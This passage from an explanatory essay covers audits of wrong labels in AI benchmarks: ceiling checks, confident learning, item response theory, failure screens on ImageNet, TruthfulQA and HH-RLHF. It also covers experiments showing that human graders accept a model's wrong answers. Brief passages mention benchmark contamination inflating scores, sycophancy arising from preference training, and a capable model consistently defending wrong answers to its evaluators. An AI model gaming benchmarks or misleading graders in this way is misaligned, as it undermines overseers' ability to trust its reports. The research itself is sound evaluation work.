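If 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, the maximum score should be 70%, but OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%. Weak tests explain part of the difference, since a correct solution can still pass them. Leaving out the tasks with weak tests raises the maximum to about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', which is still below the top score. Some solutions may have met unstated requirements by guesswork, or the original fixes may have been in the models' training data.

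An audit can overstate w, as the SciCode benchmark shows. Hu, Deng and colleagues found defects that could reject correct code in 155 of its 287 steps, or 54%. If those steps rejected all correct code, the ceiling would be 46%. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher than that on the original benchmark, and the best passed 60%, so many of the defects must have rejected only some correct solutions. For example, if the instructions leave a convention open, a model that happens to choose the one the tests use will still pass. For the ceiling check, w should count only the questions on which every correct answer would fail.

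Looking at individual questions can reveal more than the total score. The 82 flawed tasks found in SWE-bench Verified imply a ceiling of about 84%, and the top score at the time was 80.9%, so the total didn't look suspicious. But OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that reviewers at OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name, which it had evidently learned in training.

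Current scores on Humanity's Last Exam are close to the possible ceiling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2% for that model with tools, 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ceiling depends on the version of the exam. An early version, described in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, had 2,700 questions. The makers later removed questions that models could answer by searching the web and replaced some of them, leaving 2,500. Anthropic's table doesn't specify a version, but the company tested its earlier Claude Mythos Preview on the 2,500-question exam, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of those tests.

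If Fable 5.2 took the same version and 26% of that version's labels are wrong, as the results from Zhai and colleagues suggest, the highest possible score without matching any wrong labels is 74%. Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, so it would have had to either answer practically every soundly labelled question correctly or match a meaningful number of wrong labels. If it got 90% of the soundly labelled questions right, they would contribute 66.6 points, and it would have had to match the key on 29% of the flawed questions to get the other 7.6. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested matched the key on 8–20% of the flawed questions.

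The 26% figure may be too high, because some revisions fixed wording or notation and left the original answer usable. It may also be too low, because the 689 unresolved questions probably include more wrong labels. If the makers' figure of 18% is right, the ceiling is 82%, and a model that answered 90% of the correctly labelled questions right would score 73.8% while matching almost none of the wrong labels. Grading Fable 5.2's saved answers against both the original and corrected keys would show how much of its score comes from answers that experts have since rejected.

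## Statistical searches for wrong labels

Expert review is too slow for the largest benchmarks. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has 50,000 validation images. Expert reviewers in one study needed just over a minute per image, so a single pass would take more than 900 hours. Statistical searches use models' answers to decide which labels people should check first. They all treat a label as suspect when capable models' answers differ from it in a pattern that an ordinary hard question wouldn't produce.

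### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to search for wrong labels in data sorted into classes, such as photographs of animals. The method needs only the given labels and a model's predicted probability for each class.

1. Get predictions for every item from a model that didn't train on that item. A model that has memorised a wrong label will agree with it. The usual solution is to split the data into, say, four parts and train on three to predict the fourth.
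2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives the class across all the items carrying its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to another class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of items under each label, which gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
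5. Rank the items by how strongly the model prefers another class to the given one, and have people check that many from the top.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 for dogs and 0.60 for foxes. A photograph labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.85 for dog and 0.10 for fox, so the method counts it as a probable dog. Another photograph labelled "fox" gets 0.55 for dog and 0.40 for fox. The model's best guess is again a dog, but neither probability reaches its threshold, so the method doesn't count the photograph. If the model is overconfident about dogs in general, the threshold for dogs rises, which offsets the overconfidence.

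The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class. It can account for leopards being mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but not for blurry leopards being mislabelled more often than clear ones. It also wrongly flags unusual images, such as a correctly labelled airplane photographed from inside its cockpit.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten widely used test sets. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item, and its label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. By this rule, an average of 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. On ImageNet, 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged labels were wrong, or about 6% of the whole validation set.

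Experts then reviewed random samples of flagged and unflagged ImageNet images and found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, most of the problems were among them, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. More than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were images that showed both the labelled object and something from another class. If those labels count as correct, the rates fall to 28% and 7%. About 9% of all labels would then be wrong, and the search would have missed two-thirds of them. Confident learning is therefore useful for deciding which labels to check first, but the number of errors it finds can be far below the total.

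### Questions that better models fail more often

Most language benchmarks don't have a fixed set of classes, so confident learning doesn't suit them. *Item response theory*, which exam designers developed to analyse human tests, needs only a table showing which models matched the key on which questions. It describes each question by a curve:

P = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

P is the probability that a model of ability x matches the key. The question's difficulty is b. The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor g is the rate at which very weak models match the key, often by guessing. The ceiling u is the rate for very strong models.

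On a sound question, better models match the key more often. If the key is wrong, weak models may still match it by guessing or by making the same mistake as its author, while strong models work out the right answer and lose the point. The curve then falls towards zero as model ability increases. The table compares a sound four-option question (g = 0.25, u = 1) with one whose key is wrong (g = 0.6, u = 0), with a = 2 and b = 0 for both.

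| Model's ability | Matches a sound key | Matches a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 26% | 59% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 30% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 1% |

A question that is too hard for every model usually looks different from both, because even the strong models guess and the curve stays flat.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this idea to search for wrong labels. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three test mathematics and science. The other four are preference benchmarks, which show two or more responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 questions on which stronger models generally did better. They then fitted every question twice, with its ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if the zero ceiling explained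 the answers better.

The search flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong label or no clearly best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a clearly best answer had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading arguments from models on both sides, so the percentages measure agreement with another strong model. Land and Bikel read the most strongly flagged questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when neither response was clearly better.

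Simply ranking questions by how many of the ten best models missed them gave 91.5% precision in the top 200, so the formula adds less than one might expect. By GPT-5.4's verdicts, the flagged list contained about 710 defective questions, but a 3% defect rate among the other 18,290 would mean the search missed about 550 more. The method also can't fit a curve to a question on which every model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel set those questions aside and separately inspected 27 that every generative model had "failed". They judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other five questions a matter of taste.

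Some of the wrong labels were simple slips. One question asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if they each eat 4 a day. The key gives 150, and the right answer, 240, isn't among the options. Other errors spread from one benchmark to another. A calculus problem about prey dropped by a hawk has the answer 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, then reused the wrong key.

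A rule for building a dataset can also repeat the same labelling error across many items. RM-Bench tests whether judges prefer substance to style, and its hard version pairs a condensed good response with a long, polished one that contains a planted mistake. The condensing often removed too much. One task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response labelled "better" is a single sentence restating the task, and the one labelled "worse" is a working program. The search flagged 32% of the hard chat questions in RM-Bench.

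A question with a correct label can also produce a falling curve. The search flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had validated. On such questions, weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same curve as a wrong label. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged questions as candidates for human review.

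Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a related search on nine benchmarks. Their method assumes that a single underlying ability explains how models perform. Each question's statistics should then fall within a predictable range, and questions outside it are suspect. Experts found problems in up to 84% of the questions that the method sent them. Assuming a single ability is a weakness of both searches, because a model that is excellent at chemistry and poor at law can make a sound chemistry question look suspect.

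### Models that agree with wrong labels

A list of wrong labels can also help detect *contamination*, meaning that a model trained on the benchmark's own questions or labels. A model that matches a correct label may know the answer or may have memorised the label. Knowing the answer is a poor explanation for matching a wrong label, so unusually frequent matches with wrong labels suggest contamination.

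Land and Bikel found one clear case among six reward models, which score responses so developers can train other models with the scores. On flagged preference questions, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Most of these questions offer two responses, so random guessing would match the key about half the time. The peers fell below half because the search selects questions on which good models' answers differ from the key. The reward models showed no such pattern on the mathematics and science questions.

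Skywork trained this model on 40 million pairs of responses drawn from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Skywork hasn't released the data, so outsiders can't check for overlap. It might also have chosen among versions of the model by their benchmark scores, which would favour versions that happened to match the wrong labels. Or the model may have learned a preference that resembles the labelling rule. For example, a reward model that gives short responses higher scores would match many of RM-Bench's bad labels without having been trained on them.

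Models can reproduce wrong labels even without a leak from the test set. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. NASNet matched the original, wrong labels most often but came 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The networks had trained on separate images, but those images were labelled by the same process and had similar mistakes, which large networks may have learned more thoroughly. The reversal may be exaggerated, because the researchers used a ResNet-50 network to select the relabelled images and propose the corrected labels. This would favour similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

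Separating the labels that a faulty rule produced from one-off slips could help distinguish these explanations. A model could learn from other data to prefer condensed responses, but it would be unlikely to reproduce a slip such as "150 apples" by following a general rule. If the model matched many such slips, memorised labels would be the more likely explanation.

### How hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

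When models do very well on a benchmark, its makers often build a harder one with a *failure screen*, which keeps only the items that existing models get wrong. But models also "fail" items whose labels are wrong, and better models fail them more reliably. Guo (2026) measured how many wrong labels such a screen keeps in *Hard or Mislabeled?*.

ImageNet suits this experiment because people have relabelled its validation images several times. The original labelling was prone to error because, according to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw an image with one proposed label and only had to confirm or reject it. An annotator who would never have named a particular breed of spaniel might still confirm it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong,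 a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

Guo treated these new labels as the truth and left out images whose annotations were uncertain. An original label counted as correct if the object it named appeared anywhere in the image, and by this standard 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Guo then ran 66 image classifiers and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label.

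A short formula explains the increase. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of mislabelled images that survive the screen, and f the share of all images that survive. Out of N images, πN are mislabelled and πcN of those survive, while fN images survive in total. The share of survivors with wrong labels, θ, is the ratio of the two:

θ = πc / f

(θ here is unrelated to the accuracy it stood for in the score equation.) The screen raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f, because mislabelled images then survive more often than images in general.

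Of the 48,912 images with a clear annotation, 5,410 had wrong labels. The screen kept 1,833 images, or 3.7%, of which about 1,120 were mislabelled. It therefore kept about 21% of the mislabelled images and 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. Putting c = 0.21 and f = 0.037 into the formula gives 0.111 × 0.21 / 0.037, or about 0.6. The screen removed most of the mislabelled images but an even larger share of the correctly labelled ones, so the mislabelled share rose from 11% to about 60%.

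| Images kept | Share of all images | Mislabelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| One ResNet-50 fails | 24% | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.7% | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

A further 26% of the survivors were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier might have named a different object in the image. Only 11% were hard in the intended sense: correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier could identify.

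The strictest screen works much like confident learning. When Guo ranked the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label and took the same number with the lowest confidence, 58% were mislabelled, and 77% were images the screen had also kept. A benchmark's makers would publish these images as a hard test, although people who search for label errors would send them for correction.

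Keeping only the questions that models fail can greatly raise the share of wrong labels, even when few of the original labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the questions submitted to a new exam have wrong labels, and models fail 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. The exam keeps 23.75% of the submissions, and 20% of those have wrong labels (0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375). Humanity's Last Exam used such a screen, which may help explain the high error rates that auditors found in it.

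### Screens that don't fit the pattern

Guo found that the share of wrong labels among images that survived a screen depended mainly on how few survived. Each time the number of survivors halved, the share rose by a factor of about 1.4, whether Guo had added classifiers or given one classifier more attempts. A curve fitted to these screens also predicted the effect of the rule behind ImageNet-D, a benchmark of computer-generated images. When the rule was applied to ImageNet's validation images, 41.4% of the remaining images had wrong labels, compared with a predicted 41.5%.

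For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50, the curve predicted that 60% of the images kept by the screen would have wrong labels, but the actual figure was 24%. ImageNet-A's screen lets the classifier choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With all 1,000 available, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, of which 28% were mislabelled. Limiting the choice to 200 reduced the share of images kept to 2.3%, because the classifier could no longer confuse a labelled object with anything from the other 800 classes. But those confusions were about equally common for right and wrong labels, so c and f in the formula fell by similar proportions and θ hardly changed. A screen can therefore keep very few images without much increasing the proportion that are mislabelled.

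After the screen, annotators selected clear images of single objects for the published ImageNet-A. A volunteer who checked a sample of 200 of these images judged 10% of the labels wrong among those they could decide, about the same as in ordinary ImageNet. They couldn't decide on 60 of the images, so the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than the ordinary benchmark it resembles (10.5% compared with 19.2%), after its makers removed questions that annotators considered invalid. Both cases suggest that careful checking after the screen can reverse much of the rise in label errors that the screen causes.

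Other screens selected a larger share of mislabelled images than the curve predicted. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of 10,000 images collected by ImageNet's procedure. Of the images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, 67% were mislabelled, while the curve predicted 46%. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. But its best classifiers almost never misclassify a correctly labelled picture, so one of the strictest screens left 13 pictures, seven of them mislabelled.

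### Scores and rankings after correction

Guo also examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. About half of the images come from ImageNet. Of those that Guo could match to a clear new annotation, 32% had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers.

When Guo accepted the new labels alongside the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gives credit for matching a wrong label. When Guo accepted only the new labels, on the images that show at least one ImageNet class, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit on 26% of the images previously marked wrong, which added about 9 points, and lost it on 13% of those previously marked right, which removed about 8. The one-point gain is small enough to be chance.

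On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, models were wrongly marked down far more often than they were wrongly given credit. Image classifiers probably match more wrong labels because they trained on labels from the same process. The results from Volkov and colleagues fit this explanation, since the old labels had made language models look worse compared with classifiers. Their new labels for the whole validation set raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for classifiers trained on ImageNet, but by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which can read images as well as text.

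Wrong labels can also exaggerate progress. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels and found that recent classifiers' gains were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels. Some of the apparent improvement had come from learning the quirks of the original labelling process.

Rankings within a group of similar models change less. Guo compared the order of 103 models on ImageNet-Hard before and after the strict correction, using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. τ was 0.93, so about 96% of the pairs kept their order, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Northcutt and colleagues likewise found that the overall ImageNet ranking was largely unchanged after they removed the errors they had identified, even though the ranking had reversed on the mislabelled images.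 Those images were only about 3% of the test, so a 20-point difference between two models on them would change the gap in their overall scores by 0.6 points.

The models' ranking changed more when Guo kept only images whose labels were certain. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, two separate relabellings confirmed that 444 showed only the labelled object. Another 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, and one model moved eight places in the ranking. Some of that movement may be due to chance, because a ranking based on 444 images is less precise.

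An evaluator can compare a cleaned test with random subsets of the same size to separate the effect of removing flawed questions from the effect of shortening the test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten language models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used AI judges to flag three kinds of flawed question: those that appear online, those that a model can guess from the options alone, and those that break at least two of 19 rules for writing exams. Removing the questions that appeared online or were easy to guess did not change the order of the models. Removing those that broke the writing rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. The new ranking's correlation with the original was 0.927, compared with 0.986 for random subsets, a statistically significant difference.

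This is evidence about unclear wording and implausible options more than about wrong answer keys, although one of the 19 rules requires exactly one right answer. The well-written questions may also cover different subjects from the badly written ones, which alone could change the ranking. A shift of two places could still matter to a developer choosing between two leading models.

Repairs can also create new errors. MMLU-Pro made an older benchmark harder by having language models write extra wrong options. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer marked correct is "zero", but one of the new options is "does not change", which means the same thing.

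### The problem of circularity

These searches use models' answers as evidence against the labels used to grade those answers, so the searches can flag a correct label when strong models make the same mistake.

The most important safeguard is to have people judge the labels without seeing the models' answers. When crowd workers checked ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues, they saw the given label next to the model's alternative, and they chose the alternative for 25% of the flagged images. Experts, who took 13 times as long and looked up unfamiliar classes, chose it for 18% of the same images and rejected both labels more often. The model's suggestion seems to have swayed the crowd workers.

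Guo's volunteer worked blind, on 400 benchmark images mixed with repeats and 30 control images whose correct labels were already known. On the controls they could decide, the volunteer accepted all 15 correct labels but also 4 of the 14 wrong ones. This suggests that the volunteer undercounted errors, whereas circularity would produce an overcount. But this was one person, who answered "unclear" 28% of the time, and 15 correct controls are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms. Someone who wrongly rejected 18% of correct labels would still have a 5% chance of accepting all 15.

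The full relabellings of ImageNet involved more people but still depended partly on models. Beyer and colleagues' raters could only accept or reject classes that models had proposed, and Guo notes that multimodal models assisted the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes several earlier efforts that also relied on model predictions, including a check of the training set without human involvement.

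The two relabellings that Guo used agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but mostly because both accept most labels. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejects, both reject only 3,008. The main result holds under either, since 61% of the images left after the strictest screen are mislabelled according to one and 69% according to the other, but it is much less certain whether any particular label is wrong.

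Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items is another way to check a search. If 41% of flagged labels are wrong, the search has helped only if a smaller share of unflagged labels are wrong, as the expert review of ImageNet found. Land and Bikel also compared flagged and unflagged questions, but they used GPT-5.4 to judge both groups. They got almost the same ranking of suspicious questions when they repeated their analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers, so the ranking didn't depend mainly on that one model. GPT-5.4 could still share a mistake with other strong models. Specialists could test for this by reviewing a mix of flagged and unflagged questions without knowing which were which.

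AI judges are a poor substitute for those specialists. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the ImageNet-A images the volunteer had labelled, and counted a label as wrong if both models rejected it. This test caught only one of the 14 labels the volunteer considered wrong.

Testing the curve on model families left out of the fitting addresses a narrower question, whether the pattern is specific to the models used to find it. Guo fitted the curve to 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and tested it on 22 models that learned from images with captions and 14 that had first trained on much larger collections. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each group. But all the models classified the same images, and their training data may overlap. On the new images in ImageNet-V2, the average error was 10 points, so Guo advises benchmark makers to have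 people check a sample of their own survivors before relying on the curve.

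## Audits of truthfulness and preference datasets, and experiments on human graders

Labels for truthfulness and preference matter more to AI safety than labels for dog breeds, because developers use them to judge whether a model is honest and to train it to behave well. They are also harder to check, since people may dispute the answer to a question about a popular myth, and a choice between two replies may have no right answer.

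### Two complaints about TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. Its 817 questions cover 38 subjects, including health, law, finance and politics, and they wrote each one so that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. A model that learns to imitate text from the internet may learn the misconception too. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

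TruthfulQA was designed for models to answer in their own words. It also has a multiple-choice version, which became popular because a program can grade it. Critics have since complained that the wording of the options gives answers away and that some labels are wrong or open to dispute.

The giveaways arose because the makers wrote many of the false answers as paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise the same falsehood in different words. When a model sees these paraphrases side by side as options, it can rule them out without knowing anything about the subject. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine, and three of its four options are versions of "yes": miracles allow it, Jesus did it, and it can be done. If either of the first two were true, the third would be true as well. Only one option can be right, so the first two must be wrong. A model can also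 guess by picking the option least like the others.

In a sample of 256 questions, 219 were vulnerable to at least one of these tricks. In theory, a decision tree that applies both tricks and guesses among the remaining options could reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question, though this figure may be slightly too high. Random guessing would score 22.4%, and GPT-4 scored 60% at its release. When Gemini 1.5 Pro did the sorting, the decision tree scored 66.6%.

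TruthfulQA's makers responded in 2025 with a version that has one true and one false option per question, which they kept similar in form and length where they could. They also argued that models hadn't made much use of tricks for guessing answers in the older version. If its extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have scored higher on that version, but nearly all models scored higher on the new one.

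This argument rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 80% with two options and about 69% with the original options. If the tricks raised its success on the questions it doesn't know from 22% to 45%, it would score 78% with the original options, still below 80%. If it used the tricks as well as the decision tree, it would score about 92%.

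The two-option version also contains wording cues to the right answer. About 25% of its true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of its false ones. By September 2026, a simple classifier using six features of the wording, including negation, hedging and length, could tell true answers from false ones with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions. Cutting the test from 790 pairs of answers to 476 reduced this to 52%, close to chance. Fourteen open-weight models ranked in nearly the same order on the shorter test, so the cues probably had little effect on which of them looked more truthful.

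Some other tests have worse giveaways. HaluEval tests whether models can recognise invented answers, which tend to be longer than genuine ones. On its question-answering part, a rule that rejects any answer longer than 27 characters is right 93% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-3.5.

The evidence of wrong labels in TruthfulQA is weaker. Of the same 256 questions, 19 have answers that depend on a date the question doesn't specify. For example, the label for "When did the most recent pandemic occur?" is 2019, which will be wrong after the next pandemic. An undated question is a milder fault than a wrong answer, so these 19 don't show how many labels are wrong today. About 60% of the sources for the labels are Wikipedia pages, which may be good enough for a question about earthworms but less so for one about a political controversy. The benchmark's makers accept that it contains mistakes,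 but they objected when a critic who had disputed only one label called many of them bad.

Giveaways and wrong labels distort the score in different ways. A model that picks the odd option out may well choose the true answer, so the grader is right to mark it correct, but the point isn't good evidence of truthfulness. Correcting every label in the answer key wouldn't fix this. A wrong or outdated label makes a true answer count as an error, so the model appears to be repeating a myth. It can also give a model credit for repeating the old answer. An evaluator can detect giveaways by hiding the questions and checking whether a model still scores above chance, but finding wrong labels requires someone to check the facts.

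### An audit of human preferences

In 2022, Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with two alternative replies. Each label records which reply a person preferred for its helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers train models to produce the kind of reply that people chose, which may be one cause of sycophancy. They also use a separate part of the dataset to test whether a model's preferences match people's. If the person chose the worse reply, a model that prefers the better one is marked wrong.

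In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched for such labels by comparing each choice with choices in similar conversations. They showed a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, a conversation with both replies and recorded the probability it gave to the one the person had preferred. They then repeated this 15 times, each time showing the model a different similar conversation first, together with the choice a person had made there. The effect of each example is

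effect = log P(recorded choice, with the example) − log P(recorded choice, without it)

If an example lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the effect is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Song and colleagues averaged the 15 effects, compared the average with those of neighbouring conversations, and flagged the items at both extremes. A very negative value means the recorded choice conflicts with the choices people made in similar conversations. A very positive value usually means the model gave the choice a low probability from the start, and the examples raised it only somewhat.

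Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged item with the similar item that contradicted it most, and judged whether either had the wrong reply marked as better. The search flagged 450 of the 8,552 test items, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. It found errors in 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of a random sample. Since 31.5% of 450 is about 142, the 191 errors must include some of the comparison items.

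The search was therefore better than chance at finding labels that Gemini rejects, but it found only a small share of them. If Gemini rejected 18.4% of the whole test set, it would reject nearly 1,600 labels. Either the test set has many more errors than the 191, or Gemini often rejects reasonable choices.

Song and colleagues repeated the arbitration with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Each pair of arbitrators agreed on 60–68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. At least two arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38 of them. The arbitrators differed mainly in their evidence threshold for marking a label wrong, so the number of errors found depends a good deal on which model arbitrates.

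Three other models trained to be helpful and harmless mostly agreed with the arbitrators. They disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the full test set, on 73–83% of the confirmed label errors, and on 87–95% of those that all three arbitrators confirmed. Song and colleagues conclude that the benchmark penalises models for choosing the better reply.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models and the arbitrators had reached their opinions independently. They are all language models, probably with overlapping training data and similar training in how to behave. Suppose a person prefers a blunt reply for good reasons, and language models generally prefer a gentler one. The arbitrators would call the person's label an error, and the other models would agree with them. Requiring all three arbitrators to agree would select the labels that language models are most likely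 to reject, so the other models would disagree with those labels more often even if every label were sound. The search also began with a Qwen model, and two of the three models that agreed with the arbitrators were from the Qwen family. Song and colleagues acknowledge that shared assumptions may explain some of the agreement, and no people re-judged the labels.

A training experiment provides somewhat more independent evidence, because people supplied all the test labels and the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion of which replies are better. Song and colleagues audited the 160,800 training items in the same way and reversed or removed the labels that Gemini had rejected. A model trained on the repaired data matched 68.96% of the original test labels, compared with 68.45% for one trained on the unrepaired data. Deleting all the flagged training items, without using an arbitrator, gave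 68.79%. The gains are small, about 44 test items for the repaired data, but they suggest that many of the flagged labels conflict with what people usually prefer. They don't show that any particular label is a mistake, since a person with unusual but considered tastes would also disagree with the majority.

Song and colleagues also looked for errors in HelpSteer2, where people rated individual replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They searched for replies with top marks that had the same flaw as similar replies with low marks. The arbitrator confirmed 18 contradictions among 70 flagged candidates and 4 among 70 unflagged ones. Some of the top-rated replies contained invented citations or wrong dates. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent, well-formatted text impressed the raters. If so, the errors are systematic and favour replies that look good.

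### Graders who have seen the model's answer

Most human graders read a model's answer before deciding whether it is right, and many expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested how well people judge answers under these conditions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

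The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They first estimated the probability of each option on their own. Then they questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and revised their estimates. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its initial answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both options.

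Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterwards, while the model itself was 75% accurate. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). Reading arguments for both options did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong.

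Accuracy alone doesn't show how well the participants did as graders. The model was wrong on one question for each participant, 192 in all, and participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of them. They therefore accepted about 62% of its wrong answers (their false-positive rate). Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers (their sensitivity), a gap of only about 20 points. They would have been right more often, 75% of the time, if they had accepted everything the model said.

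Even the 72 successes overstate participants' ability to catch mistakes. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. Looking for contradictions works only if a model's false claims are inconsistent, and a more capable model may defend a wrong answer consistently.

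The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions in the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read a detailed answer from GPT-4 and gave a second probability, then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

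The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% for participants who received them and 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More worryingly, participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

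Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, although an answer can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion. Confirmation bias would explain this, but the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of question difficulty. Twenty minutes of research on an obscure legal point may turn up misleading evidence whether or not the researcher has seen the model's answer. Ten people who did the task without any AI assistance were 73% accurate, about the same as everyone else, so reading GPT-4's answers doesn't seem to have lowered accuracy overall. A better test would randomly show people either a right or a wrong answer to the same question and compare their conclusions after they research it.

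In an earlier, more encouraging experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model could alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model was part of the reason. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, people who reached the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who reached the wrong one (5.6). A repeat of the original experiment showed a larger difference (3.6 against 5.8).

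A person using a model's answers could score higher than either would alone without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they will be right on 40% plus 70% of the other 60%, or 82%. This advantage shrinks as the model learns what the person knows, and disappears if it learns all of it.

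The number of messages is only indirect evidence of this strategy, because people also send more messages about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. The pattern was absent on questions about long stories, where people working with the model had also done better, so the strategy doesn't explain their improvement there. But the reanalysis shows that high accuracy from people working with a model doesn't prove that they can detect its errors.

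### When models grade better than experts

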